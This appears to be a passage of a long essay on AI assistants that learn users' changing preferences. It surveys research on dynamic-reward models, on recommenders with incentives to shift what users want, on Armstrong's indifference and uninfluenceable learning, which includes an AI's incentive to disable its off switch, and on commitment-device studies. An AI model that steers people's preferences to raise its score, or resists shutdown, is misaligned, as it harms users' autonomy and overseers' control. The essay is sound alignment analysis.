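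Nobody lies to this man or pressures him. He discusses the question with a philosopher and reaches a meta-preference that he holds permanently. On Frankfurt's later view, the meta-preference is the man's own because he accepts it as his. Yet the scheduler chose it by choosing the appointment. The post leaves open what principle the scheduler should use. The scheduler can't decide by what the man will endorse, because he will endorse either outcome. The scheduler also can't avoid influencing him, because the case requires that he meet someone.

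The case depends on his first meeting settling the matter permanently. Most people could change their minds after hearing both philosophers, and a conscientious scheduler would arrange both meetings. But a weaker version of the problem would remain, because one philosopher must still speak first, and the first argument can have some influence even if it doesn't settle the matter. An assistant that helps people while it learns what they want has many chances to affect their preferences in this way, because it must list some option first and choose how to phrase its question.

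### A model in which the person can change

The usual mathematical model of an AI system's decisions is the *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and one reward function that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues extend it into the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, by adding a set of cognitive states, written θ (theta). A cognitive state covers anything that affects how a person evaluates the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

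In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him one, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In that state, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to enjoy them. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he wants it always to show them, even if he loses interest.

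| | Natural Bob's score | Influenced Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| The system does nothing | +10 | −100 |
| The system shows a conspiracy theory | −100 | +100 |

Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, because no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Somebody must choose whose scores to use. If H is the *horizon*, the number of steps that count, the system maximises a sum of the form

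R_θ(step 0) + R_θ(step 1) + … + R_θ(step H − 1)

and the designer has to decide which θ goes into each term.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the designer scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Showing him conspiracies scores −100 at the first step, when he still has his natural preferences, and 100 at every later one. Over H steps, the total is −100 + 100(H − 1), compared with 10H for doing nothing. Over two steps, influence scores 0 and inaction 20, so the system leaves Bob alone. Over three steps, influence scores 100 and inaction 30. With any horizon above two, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objected when it started.

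A designer who treats Bob's cognitive state as one more fact about the world, and so returns to the ordinary model, still has to choose how to score a step on which Bob changes. The most natural answer is to score it by Bob's preferences at that moment, which is the same choice that led to influence in this calculation.

### Seven ways of keeping score

Carroll and colleagues compare seven such objectives on several examples. An eighth, ParetoUD, allows only policies that every version of the person finds at least as good as inaction. One example is Derek, who longs to be a poet but would dislike the life if his assistant motivated him to take it up. In the table, Bob starts in his natural state and the horizon is long enough for influence to be worthwhile.

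| Objective | Whose judgement counts at each step | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that step | Show conspiracies | Leave him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Show conspiracies | Encourage poetry until the last step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry |
| Natural-shift | The person he would have been by then without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry |
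| Constrained | The person at that step, but the system may not alter how he develops | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The person at that step, with no later steps considered | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |

Some of these objectives resemble rules for choosing which of a person's statements to follow. Real-time reward is close to obeying the latest statement, initial reward to enforcing the earliest, and final reward to trusting hindsight. A system can therefore follow one of these rules exactly and still gain more reward by influencing the person who makes the statement.

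Final reward gives a system the most room to pick the statement that suits it. Even with a horizon of one step, the system gets more reward by showing Bob a conspiracy theory, because the changed Bob will score that step at +100. If the system had done nothing, natural Bob would have scored it at only +10. In Derek's case, the best policy encourages him to write until the last step and then stops. He then recovers his old longing for poetry and judges the whole period by it. A system that makes a new plan at every step always plans to stop later, so it never stops encouraging him.

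Initial reward can give a system a reason to change a person's preferences, even though it looks safer because it ignores the later ones. Derek's first self wants him to be a poet, and the system can achieve that only by turning him into a man who scores each further step as a poet at −10. Carroll and colleagues give a second, admittedly less plausible example. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. To satisfy him, the system makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but his new self is worried and still falling short, and scores the result at −5.

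Optimizing for initial reward can also trap people in the preferences they started with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and pull him back if he drifts away. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he may say he wants to stay as he is.

Real-time reward works well for Derek, but it can lead to a policy that no version of the person wants. In another example, a person in his original state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, he scores everything 20 points higher, so inaction gets 25 and influence gets 20. Both versions prefer inaction. Over ten steps, constant inaction totals 5 × 10 = 50, while influencing him for nine steps and then stopping totals 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system therefore chooses to influence him, against the preference of both versions,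 because the influenced version gives higher scores.

A defender of real-time reward could say that if influenced Bob's higher scores mean he really is that much happier, perhaps turning him into a conspiracy theorist improves his life. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes that scores given by different versions of Bob measure the same thing, and that adding them up over time gives the value of a life. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Natural Bob also couldn't protect himself by exaggerating his objection to outweigh all the later gains, because influenced Bob could exaggerate his enthusiasm in return, and so on without end. The defence would be stronger if someone could measure well-being without relying on either Bob's testimony, but the scores in these examples stand for what a preference-learning method would get from asking him.

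Natural-shift reward and constrained reward both rely on an *inaction baseline*, meaning what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This works well for Bob, who would have stayed as he was. But it rules out a good deal of help that people want, such as a tutor or a therapy chatbot that changes them in ways they would not have changed alone. In most of the examples, constrained reward allows no policy except inaction. Natural-shift reward still lets the system push Derek into poetry, because he would have gone on longing for it anyway. And some situations have no obvious inaction baseline, because the system has to act, as the scheduler with the two philosophers does.

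With privileged reward, the designer picks the version of the person whose judgement counts. That may be the right thing to do, but the designer can't work out which version to pick from the scores alone. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When she is tired she doesn't want the nudge, and once she is energised she wants the trainer always to nudge her. Her scores are identical to those of Bob, whose case involves conspiracy theories, so no formula that uses only those scores can make the system nudge Diana but leave Bob alone. People who want the two treated differently are relying on their views about exercise and conspiracy theories, and a company that profits from influencing its customers may liken the influenced customer to the energised Diana.

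Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommenders to maximise clicks over time comes closest to optimising real-time reward, and that the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles optimising final reward. Both comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, partly because the people who rate a chatbot's answers are often not its users. Designers may choose one of these objectives without realising that the choice affects which version of a person they serve.

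### Planning further ahead

Bob was safe from being changed over two steps but not over three. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for real-time reward. In their theorem, a person has two possible reward functions, and the setting has finitely many states and no randomness. One action permanently moves her from the first reward function to the second. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy could without it, then every best policy changes her when the horizon is long enough.

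This is because a one-time loss can't outweigh a gain that continues indefinitely. Bob falls outside the theorem, because he recovers if the system stops, but the arithmetic is similar. The first influence scores −100 instead of the +10 for inaction, a loss of 110 points. Each later step gains 90 over inaction, so two of them make up the loss. A stronger initial objection would delay the point at which influence raises the total score, but wouldn't prevent it. If natural Bob had scored the first influence at −10,000, the system would have needed a horizon of 113 steps.

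Planning over fewer steps rules out influence that takes many steps to carry out, and some influence that at first loses more reward than it soon gains. But it can also make a system overlook the later harm of influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait attracts a click now but makes the user trust the recommendations less afterwards, so a system that considers only the next click always chooses it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They add that a longer horizon might in turn let a recommender discover how to make its use addictive.

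It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. A recommender that chooses one video at a time can still plan ahead in effect, if it chooses by how long it predicts the user will keep watching in that session. That prediction depends on what the user and the recommender do after the video. If the recommender is repeatedly retrained on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will converge on the policy a long-range planner would have found.

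### Conflicts at a single moment

The DR-MDP describes Bob, who wants different things at different times, better than it describes the smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't. The smoker is in one cognitive state, and the model gives each cognitive state only one reward function, so somebody must first interpret his craving and his wish and combine them into a single set of scores. Carroll and colleagues describe a person's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art preference-learning method would produce from the person's current evaluations. A method that learns from what the smoker buys will mostly pick up the craving, while one that learns from what he says about his habit may mostly pick up the wish.

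Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express meta-preferences explicitly. Natural Bob's opposition to becoming a conspiracy theorist appears only in the low score he gives to the action that would make him one. He can't object to the change itself, or say that he would accept it if it came from reading widely but not if a recommender engineered it. They suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one reward function to another. The smoker could then give a high score to losing his craving, whatever he thinks of cigarettes today.

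The model also leaves out versions of a person that no available action can bring about. The smoker may want to become someone who has never craved a cigarette, but no treatment could make him that. A designer can still use an unreachable self as the privileged judge, but the other six objectives leave it out. The mathematics of choosing between first- and second-order desires is therefore much less developed than that of choosing between earlier and later selves. The invented calculation with six statements counts both levels of desire, but only by treating a second-order desire as one more option on the list.

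### From an incentive to behaviour

An objective creates an *influence incentive* when every best policy under it changes what the person comes to want, compared with the inaction baseline. But a trained system may be far from the best policy. It may never learn during training that influencing people would score better under the objective, or it may have too little effect on people to change them. Real people are also much harder to change than Bob, who converts in a single step. Carroll and colleagues present their examples as proofs that each objective can fail, and leave the study of real human data to later work. They also write that it is still an open question whether today's recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies.

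An influence incentive doesn't imply an intention either. Suppose designers reward a system only for behaving as randomly as possible. If its random behaviour changes what people want, Carroll and colleagues count this as an influence incentive, even though the system isn't rewarded for influencing anyone. Other researchers say an incentive exists only if the system could improve its score by controlling the person's preferences. The broader definition is useful for working out what successful training might do to people, while the narrower one is closer to the worry that a learner picks whichever statement suits it.

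A badly trained system may also change people by mistake, even when its objective gives it no incentive to. So evidence that users' preferences changed doesn't show that the system was responding to an incentive, and finding an incentive doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. To connect the two, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not use the system, and then check whether the difference raised the system's score. Similarly, an assistant may ask about dinner at ten at night because the answers it gets then raise its score, or because that is when Alice opens the app, so the timing alone doesn't show that it was responding to an incentive.

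## Weighing every statement, or fixing the rule in advance

An assistant can gain by choosing among Alice's statements only if one of them is supposed to override the others. Some philosophers and AI researchers think instead that each statement is evidence of something that matters to her, and that a listener should weigh them all. Other researchers would still let one statement override the others, but would fix the rule for deciding which one before any conflict arises, so the assistant has nothing left to choose.

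### A share for every self

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that when a person's values change over time, a rational decision combines the different values that her past, present and future selves assign to the possible outcomes. Pettigrew first rejects three ways to avoid combining them. A person could deny that her basic values ever change, use a higher-order set of values to judge the changing ones, or hold that one set is the true one regardless of what she wants.

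On Pettigrew's view, the value of an outcome is

a × (its value to past selves) + b × (its value to the present self) + c × (its value to future selves)

where the weights a, b and c add up to 1. The probabilities come from the present self alone. A woman deciding whether to have a child would use what she now knows about her health and income, but she would also count what the child would mean to the parent she might become.

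The result can depend on how much detail she uses to describe the outcomes. "Alice eats a burger" leaves out whether her test results were good, which matters a great deal to her at breakfast but may not matter at ten at night. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about.

The blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I* gives a moral reason for weighing the preferences of past and future selves. Future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves may deserve some because they made sacrifices that put the present self where she is. Parfit would object to giving past selves any weight, but a small weight wouldn't oblige him to write the poems his younger self longed to write, because it would affect the decision only if his other selves were nearly indifferent. The argument from sacrifice seems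 strongest for a past self who gave something up, such as a student who worked nights to pay for her degree, while a boy who merely wanted to be a poet may have given up nothing.

### Dinner by arithmetic

Pettigrew's examples are changes that take years, such as becoming a parent, but the same calculation works for one evening. In this example, doing nothing means that Alice's assistant is switched off and she deals with dinner herself. This option scores 0 both for calm Alice, who speaks at breakfast, and for tempted Alice, who speaks at ten at night. The assistant could instead refuse her order and remind her why she asked it to refuse, place the order at once, or first offer a healthier version of the meal. The scores here are invented.

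| | Calm Alice | Tempted Alice | Total at equal weights | Total with calm Alice at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | +10 | −6 | 2 | −1.2 |
| Order at once | −8 | +5 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| Offer a healthier version first | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At equal weights, the assistant should refuse. If calm Alice's weight is 0.3 and tempted Alice's is 0.7, it should order the burger. In general, if calm Alice's weight is w, refusing is worth 16w − 6, ordering is worth 5 − 13w, and the healthier offer is always worth 1. Ordering is best when w is below about 0.31, refusing is best when w is above about 0.44, and the healthier offer is best in between, so whoever sets the weight determines which of the three the assistant should choose.

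Changing the scale of the scores has the same effect as changing the weights. If tempted Alice expresses herself three times as strongly, her scores become −18, +15 and +3. At equal weights, refusing is then worth −4, ordering 3.5 and the healthier offer 2, so ordering the burger comes out best again. Calling two weights equal therefore requires a way to compare how much a dinner matters to someone at breakfast with how much it matters to them at ten at night.

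A person deciding for herself can choose the weights as part of the decision. But if an assistant chooses them for her, it has another way to interpret her preferences in its own favour. A food delivery company, for example, could easily defend a weight of 0.3 by arguing that tempted Alice is the one who will eat the meal.

Fixing the weights in advance prevents this, but the assistant can still change the scores. Suppose it soothes Alice's worries, so that in her calm moments she scores a refusal at only +2 and the burger at −2. At equal weights, refusing is now worth −2 and ordering 1.5. Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards, but she may approve only because it changed her values. His alternative draws on the weighted combination, which counts the later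 self's values alongside those of her other selves. That limits how much the assistant can gain from Alice's new contentment, but it can still gain enough to change the result, as the example shows.

### Weights that come from the person

Armstrong has sketched a way for an AI to weigh a person's preferences largely according to her own meta-preferences. The AI would collect the judgements she makes in ordinary thinking, for instance that one outcome is better than another or that something she did was a mistake. It would leave out judgements she would make only in extreme situations, such as when on drugs, because people can come to endorse almost anything under those conditions. It would weight each judgement by how strongly she holds it and, by default, add up the weighted judgements.

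One of his examples is a man who likes bacon and also wants to stay slim. In a simplified version with invented numbers, his liking for bacon has a weight of 60 and his wish to be slim has a weight of 50, so the AI favors bacon. He also believes, with a weight of 20, that short-term pleasures should count for less. Subtracting 20 from the liking for bacon leaves 40, so the AI favors staying slim. If he instead believed that he shouldn't worry about being slim, the AI would reduce the weight of that wish, but never below zero, because not caring about being slim is different from wanting to be fat.

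The man hasn't formed some of his preferences yet. He may have no view about liposuction, and the view he forms could depend on whether someone describes the surgery as a way for lazy people to cheat or for efficient people to save time. Armstrong would have the AI estimate the views the man would reach in a range of possible futures and average them. It would count only futures in which the man thinks about the question and the AI doesn't rig his answer. Armstrong considers it vital to define those futures but acknowledges that he hasn't yet done so. Without that definition, the AI could shape the man's preferences by choosing which futures to count.

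Strong enough meta-preferences can also change the method itself, for example by replacing the sum with a rule that protects whichever preference is least satisfied. Armstrong acknowledges that several of his choices are arbitrary. He wants an adequate result, and thinks that attempts at an elegant one tend to leave out large parts of what people care about. One problem he leaves unsolved is that many people would, on principle, want something else if they were told that a machine had calculated what they want.

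A critic of the proposal worried that many people have poor or half-formed meta-preferences, and that an AI that turned these into a permanent goal would deprive people of the chance to find out they were wrong. The critic preferred to wait until there was more agreement about how to do philosophy, but feared that competition between AI developers would prevent this. The critic also asked what the AI should do for someone whose main meta-preference is to work out their values by doing philosophy, since the AI would apparently have to learn to do philosophy too.

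Armstrong answered that he would give ordinary preferences more weight where a person's meta-preferences were bad, and that he was working on the problem of people who are ignorant but confident. He wants a stable result because he expects an AI with unstable goals to drift towards stable ones anyway, perhaps worse ones. This is a reasonable answer to people who think no further reflection is needed, but it doesn't help those who value continued moral growth, and Armstrong concedes that his approach will be hard on them. A food assistant could redo the calculation every month, but each new calculation would give it another chance to choose when to ask and to influence the answers.

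### Acting only where every self agrees

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel don't weigh a person's choices against each other. They count one option as better for her than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the time of day or the wording of the question. If she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, they don't rank the two. An analyst may first discard some choices, for instance where there is evidence that she misunderstood her options. But discarding Alice's evening choices merely because she makes them in the evening would assume, without argument, that her evening preferences shouldn't count.

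If both versions of Alice choose whatever they score highest, this criterion settles very little. Calm Alice would pick the refusal over the burger, and tempted Alice would do the opposite. The healthier offer doesn't rank above either option, because one version of Alice always prefers the alternative. It ranks only above doing nothing, so the assistant has three permissible actions and no guidance about which to take.

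Carroll and colleagues developed ParetoUD, which gives a more definite answer because it compares every policy with inaction. A policy passes if every version of the person that the system could bring about scores it at least as high as doing nothing. In symbols, if EU_θ is the total that version θ expects from a policy, the condition is

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. In Alice's case, refusing fails because tempted Alice scores it at −6, and ordering fails because calm Alice scores it at −8. The healthier offer passes, and both versions score it above inaction, so the assistant can make the offer without anyone deciding how much each version counts.

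This result required an option that both versions of Alice liked slightly. If the restaurant has no healthier version, or if tempted Alice gives the delay even a slightly negative score, such as −0.1, ParetoUD permits only inaction. The same is true for Bob and the conspiracy theories, where inaction seems right. But ParetoUD also forbids an AI trainer to nudge tired Diana to exercise, because her scores match Bob's. Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings inaction may be the only policy that passes. They suggest that a designer who finds no room for unambiguously good actions might ask whether to build the system at all.

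Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this caution makes the criterion nearly useless in practice, because inaction always passes and in realistic cases little else would. They are right when there is sharp disagreement, but the problem is less severe when the system has many options and can look for a compromise. The criterion also gives a veto to any version of the person that some policy could create. If an assistant could turn Alice into someone who lives for burgers, it must satisfy that Alice too, even if it never creates her.

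ParetoUD also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If doing nothing leaves Alice's refusal instruction in force, the healthier offer is worth −9 to calm Alice and +7 to tempted Alice compared with a refusal, so it fails and refusing is the only policy left. If the app instead orders a burger every Friday unless the assistant intervenes, the healthier offer is worth +9 to calm Alice and −4 to tempted Alice compared with the burger, so it fails again and the burger arrives. A company that chose the app's default settings would therefore determine the outcome, even if its assistant followed ParetoUD exactly.

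### Removing the reward for steering

All of these methods require someone to choose weights, futures or a baseline. Another approach is to design the learner so that it gains nothing from influencing which instruction it receives.

Armstrong adapted an earlier idea about off switches. An AI that expects its operators to switch it off has a reason to disable the switch. He proposed adjusting its score so that being switched off was worth exactly as much to it as carrying on, and then applied the same adjustment to changes in values. Suppose an agent pursues goal u and receives a signal to pursue goal v instead. From then on its score is

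v − (what it expected to achieve on v) + (what it would have expected to achieve on u if its goal had not changed)

Both expectations are fixed at the moment of the change. To give the last term a definite meaning, Armstrong sends the signal through a device with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. The agent can then calculate what it would expect to achieve if the signal were blocked.

Without the adjustment, the assistant earns three points for delivering a burger and one for helping Alice cook, so it avoids asking her at breakfast. With the adjustment, if it asks and learns that it should help her cook, it expects 1 − 1 + 3 = 3 points after the change, the same as before. It gains nothing by avoiding the question or by making sure she is hungry when it asks. After the change, the two corrections are constants, so it can raise its score only by doing better at helping her cook.

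This removes the reward for timing the question, and for shaping Alice so that she gives a different instruction. The designers must still interpret her messages, because they have to specify which ones count as a signal to change goals. Some shaping is also still rewarded. If the assistant's current goal is to satisfy Alice, soothing her raises its score on that goal even if her instruction stays the same.

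Indifference also has drawbacks. The agent gives no weight to anything it will value only later, so before breakfast the assistant would throw out tomorrow's vegetables to make the burger very slightly better. It has no reason to seek instructions or maintain the mechanism for receiving them. Armstrong also reports a concern that such an agent could build other agents that lack the mechanism. A designer can add a motive for learning. This upsets the balance that keeps the agent indifferent, but Armstrong argues that the motive's effects could at least be estimated.

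### Learning something already settled

Armstrong would prefer a learner that tries to learn the truth about a person's values but can't gain by changing what it finds. Someone who knows that tomorrow's forecast will convince her it will rain should already be convinced. Armstrong applies the same principle to values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". For every action the learner could take, its expected later confidence that a given set of values is right must equal its current confidence. This must also hold when the learner takes any further fact as given, such as which option is easier to carry out. Otherwise it could avoid a message that favours whichever option is harder.

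Suppose the assistant is 50% confident that Alice most wants a healthy dinner and is certain that at ten at night she will ask for a burger. Under this requirement, hearing her request can't lower its confidence, because it knew in advance what she would say. It therefore gains nothing by choosing to ask her at ten. If it can't fully predict her answer, it can still learn from asking, and it will ask whenever the information would improve its decision and asking has no downside. Armstrong admitted that it wasn't clear how to build such an agent, or whether the requirement was too strict to be useful.

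Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg (2020) developed the idea in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They call a learning process *unriggable* if the learner's behaviour can't push the result, on average, towards one reward function or another. They call it *uninfluenceable* if what the learner finds out depends only on facts about its environment that its own behaviour doesn't alter. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse also holds if the range of possible environments is rich enough. The contents of a note that Alice sealed on January 1 are such a fact, since they are the same whether the assistant opens it at breakfast or at ten at night. "Whatever Alice says when asked" doesn't qualify, because the assistant can choose when to ask.

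Uninfluenceable learning therefore blocks timing and any shaping that works by changing what the learner will find. It doesn't prevent interpreting, because the designers choose which fact the assistant should treat as Alice's preference, and they could choose badly. A sealed note can't include what she has learned since January. Designers could instead have the assistant use what she would have said this morning if it had never spoken to her, but it would have to estimate that answer because she never gave it. The man whose view depends on which philosopher he meets first has no settled preference to discover.

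A learner that can't influence its goal may still influence the person while pursuing it. For example, an assistant that read in such a note that Derek wants to be a poet would influence Derek while pursuing that goal.

### Limits on how far a person may be moved

Kanwal and Tran address this remaining problem. They regard influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and often good, and they want designers to control it. In their framework, a system tries to improve a person's well-being but may use only policies that satisfy constraints they call meta-preferences, though designers may end up setting these constraints.

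The *bounded influence* constraint compares what a person would want each day under the system's policy and under a baseline policy. The gap must never exceed a fixed maximum, and the sum of the daily gaps over the whole period must not exceed a fixed budget. Suppose Alice's concern for her health would stay at 80 on a scale of 100 without the assistant, the daily maximum is 30 and the budget is 100. An assistant that lowers her concern by 25 points for three days uses 75 points and stays within both limits. One that permanently raises her concern by 5 points uses up the budget in twenty days. The constraint can therefore allow a large, brief change but rule out a small, lasting one, even if Alice wanted the lasting change.

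The formula has another gap, because it compares average preferences. Suppose an assistant were equally likely to make Alice much more or much less concerned about her health, by the same amount. The average would stay the same, so the formula would register no influence. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this. As written, the daily maximum limits how far she may be from the baseline on any given day, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change.

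Their other constraints would cover some of what this one misses. *Epistemic integrity* forbids a system from making a person's factual beliefs less accurate, so the assistant couldn't reassure Alice with a false account of her test results. *Reflective endorsement* requires that she not be too dissatisfied when she looks back on the whole course of events. *Inner coherence* limits the conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values. But the assistant could reduce that conflict by talking her out of caring about her health, and she might then look back contentedly. So the last two constraints rely on bounded influence to stop the system from producing the harmony and approval that they measure.

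The proposal mainly addresses shaping. It doesn't say which of Alice's preferences should give way when they conflict, so it leaves interpreting largely open. Kanwal and Tran present it as a sketch and do not test it. They don't set the limits, the measure of distance or the baseline, and they say that each choice involves value judgements. In education, for example, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline instead of inaction, which would allow the system to change a student a good deal. Likewise, an assistant could encourage Alice more if the baseline were a good dietitian than if it were inaction.

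### A rule written at breakfast

Alice could make some of these choices herself by giving the assistant a *conflict rule*, an instruction about which statement to follow when two conflict. She might write at breakfast, "If I ask at night for something I ruled out in the morning, follow what I said in the morning, unless I mention news from my doctor. I can change this at any breakfast." The rule is an earlier commitment, so it needs the same support as any other, including foresight and a way out.

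A conflict rule blocks interpreting in the cases it covers. It also blocks some timing, since the assistant gains nothing from asking at ten if answers given at ten don't count. In the earlier illustration with six statements, the assistant averaged 0.5 under a fixed rule and about 0.86 when it chose freely. Suppose Alice's rule covers nine conflicts in ten, and the assistant chooses freely in the tenth. It then averages 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.86, or about 0.54, so even this incomplete rule removes most of the advantage of choosing freely.

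That holds only if the assistant doesn't decide which conflicts the rule covers. Otherwise, it can apply the rule when it likes the result and find an exception when it doesn't, which brings its average back to 0.86. Unclear wording makes this possible. For example, Alice ruled out fast food, and the assistant may have to decide whether a supermarket pizza counts. A rule could send doubtful cases to a default that the assistant doesn't choose, such as declining to order and telling Alice why.

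The assistant can also influence the rule while Alice is writing it. If the app offers "always follow my latest request" as a pre-ticked option, many users will probably leave it ticked. An independent template would help, as would letting people write the rule before the assistant can influence them. Neither helps when Alice didn't foresee a conflict or when someone never writes a rule, and the designer's default then applies.

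### Asking when the conflict appears

An assistant without a rule could ask Alice to settle each conflict as it comes up. When she orders the burger, it would show her the earlier message and ask which one to follow. Alice then resolves the contradiction herself, so the assistant can't resolve it by interpreting her statements. If the designers require it to ask whenever a new request contradicts an old one, it also can't wait for a convenient time to ask.

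But this conflict comes up at ten at night. If the assistant asks her then and obeys the answer, it in effect gives calm Alice a weight of zero, so ordering scores 5, the healthier offer 1 and refusing −6. The question does remind her, which may be enough on some evenings. A designer who wants calm Alice to count for more could have the assistant apply the answer only to that evening's dinner and ask at breakfast what it should do next time, though by then she has already eaten the burger.

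The assistant can still affect the answer through its wording. "Do you want to stick to your plan?" and "Shall I go ahead with your order?" are about the same burger, but she may answer them differently. The assistant can also cause the conflict, for instance by sending her a discount code at a quarter to ten. Designers could set the wording in advance and forbid such messages, but a delivery company would have to accept losing the sales.

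Frequent questions become a burden, and people who see the same one every night may stop reading it. The problem is extreme for the smoker, who spends most of the day wanting a cigarette and wishing he didn't. An assistant that asked whenever this conflict appeared would have to ask him about every cigarette.

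## What studies of people show about binding and second-order desires

A rule that Alice writes at breakfast should bind her at dinner only if several things are true. Her request for a refusal has to express a considered view and not just a mood. She should be glad afterwards that the assistant held her to it, or at least be better off. If the rule appeals to what she wants to want, that wish has to be more than a repetition of what other people approve of. Economists and psychologists have studied parts of this, mostly with savings accounts, gyms and groceries.

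### Who asks to be bound

If people ask for commitment because they know they will give in, those who reverse their plans should ask for it more often than those who stick to them.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, found some support for this at a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had set. Of these, 202 (28.4%) opened one. The survey had included hypothetical questions about taking money sooner or later, and women whose answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open the account. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group.

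Some of these women may have wanted to protect their savings from their husbands rather than from their later selves. IPA's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary from a research organisation that worked on the study, reports that married women with little bargaining power spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered the account. A wife who locks up her savings so that her husband can't spend them has no conflict with herself. An assistant that received only her request couldn't know that this was her reason.

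Reversals themselves are common. According to Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference*, 62% to 82% of people in Read and van Leeuwen's snack study who had picked a healthy snack in advance switched to an unhealthy one on the day, depending on how hungry they were at each choice. They had not known they would get to choose again, so they had no reason to ask to be held to their first choice.

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) ran a free home delivery service for 389 customers of two grocery stores in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles, without telling them it was an experiment. Customers had a budget and chose from 20 foods a week before delivery. On the day, the delivery person brought the order and some extra food, and unexpectedly offered to let them swap up to four items. Forty-six percent swapped at least one. The new selections had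 fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

In later weeks, customers could choose before the delivery to have no chance to swap, and 53% did. But customers who had swapped food in the first week were less likely to make this choice (44%) than those who had not (60%). Sadoff and colleagues first ran the study in Chicago and found the same pattern when they repeated it in Los Angeles.

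In these figures, customers who asked to be bound were slightly less likely to need it than customers overall. Of every 100 customers, 46 had swapped groceries, and about 20 of those later asked to be bound. About 32 of the other 54 also asked. So only 38% of those who asked had shown any tendency to reverse their choices, compared with 46% of all customers. Perhaps this is because the consistent customers gave up nothing by asking. Someone who doesn't intend to swap her groceries may just find it simpler to say no in advance.

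### Contracts to exercise more, and to exercise less

A study at a gym in the American Midwest gives a stronger reason for doubt. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) asked 1,248 members to choose between $80 outright and $80 only if they visited at least 12 times in the next four weeks. They offered similar contracts for 8 and 16 visits. The conditional payment can never be worth more money, so the obvious reason to choose it is to put pressure on oneself. The share who chose the contract was 64% for 8 visits, 49% for 12, and 32% for 16.

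The researchers then offered the same $80 on condition that the member visit *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% of members took these contracts. Members who took a contract to go at least 12 times were more likely than others to take one to go fewer than 12 times, though nobody can want both. A reason to exercise less, such as an injury or an exam, would not explain this overlap. In the version of the paper accepted in 2021, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of the people who took contracts for more visits also took contracts for fewer.

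Carrera and colleagues' main explanation is that people judge the value of such contracts with some error. Because the choice is yes or no, a small error can lead someone who is nearly indifferent to take a contract one day and turn it down another. Some may also have felt pressure to accept whatever the researchers proposed. The researchers checked two simpler explanations, that members confused the two kinds of contract or weren't paying attention, and found that neither accounted for the pattern.

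They also have evidence, from how members valued payments per visit, that many did want to change their own behaviour. If a member expects to go to the gym eight times, an extra dollar per visit would bring her about $8. If she values the raise at more than $8, she must value something besides the money, most likely the push it gives her to go more often. On average, members valued each additional visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00.

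This measure of wanting to change was unrelated to who took the contracts. Randomly chosen members saw a record of their past visits and learned that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. The information raised the value they put on changing their behaviour but lowered their demand for contracts to exercise more. That makes sense if people who know themselves better also know they may miss the target and lose the $80.

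The wish to act differently seems real, but whether someone signs a contract is a poor guide to whether they have it. The Philippine and American results are compatible, because the Philippine participants had to go to some trouble to open an account and keep money in it, while the American participants ticked boxes in an online survey. In the Philippine study, the answers that predicted take-up did so only among women.

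Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, count more than 50 economics studies of how many people want commitment, with take-up ranging from 11% to 93%. Much of this variation must reflect real differences between the people and the products, but the way researchers ask also seems to matter. Take-up tends to be highest when people rank their options and lowest when they put a price on them.

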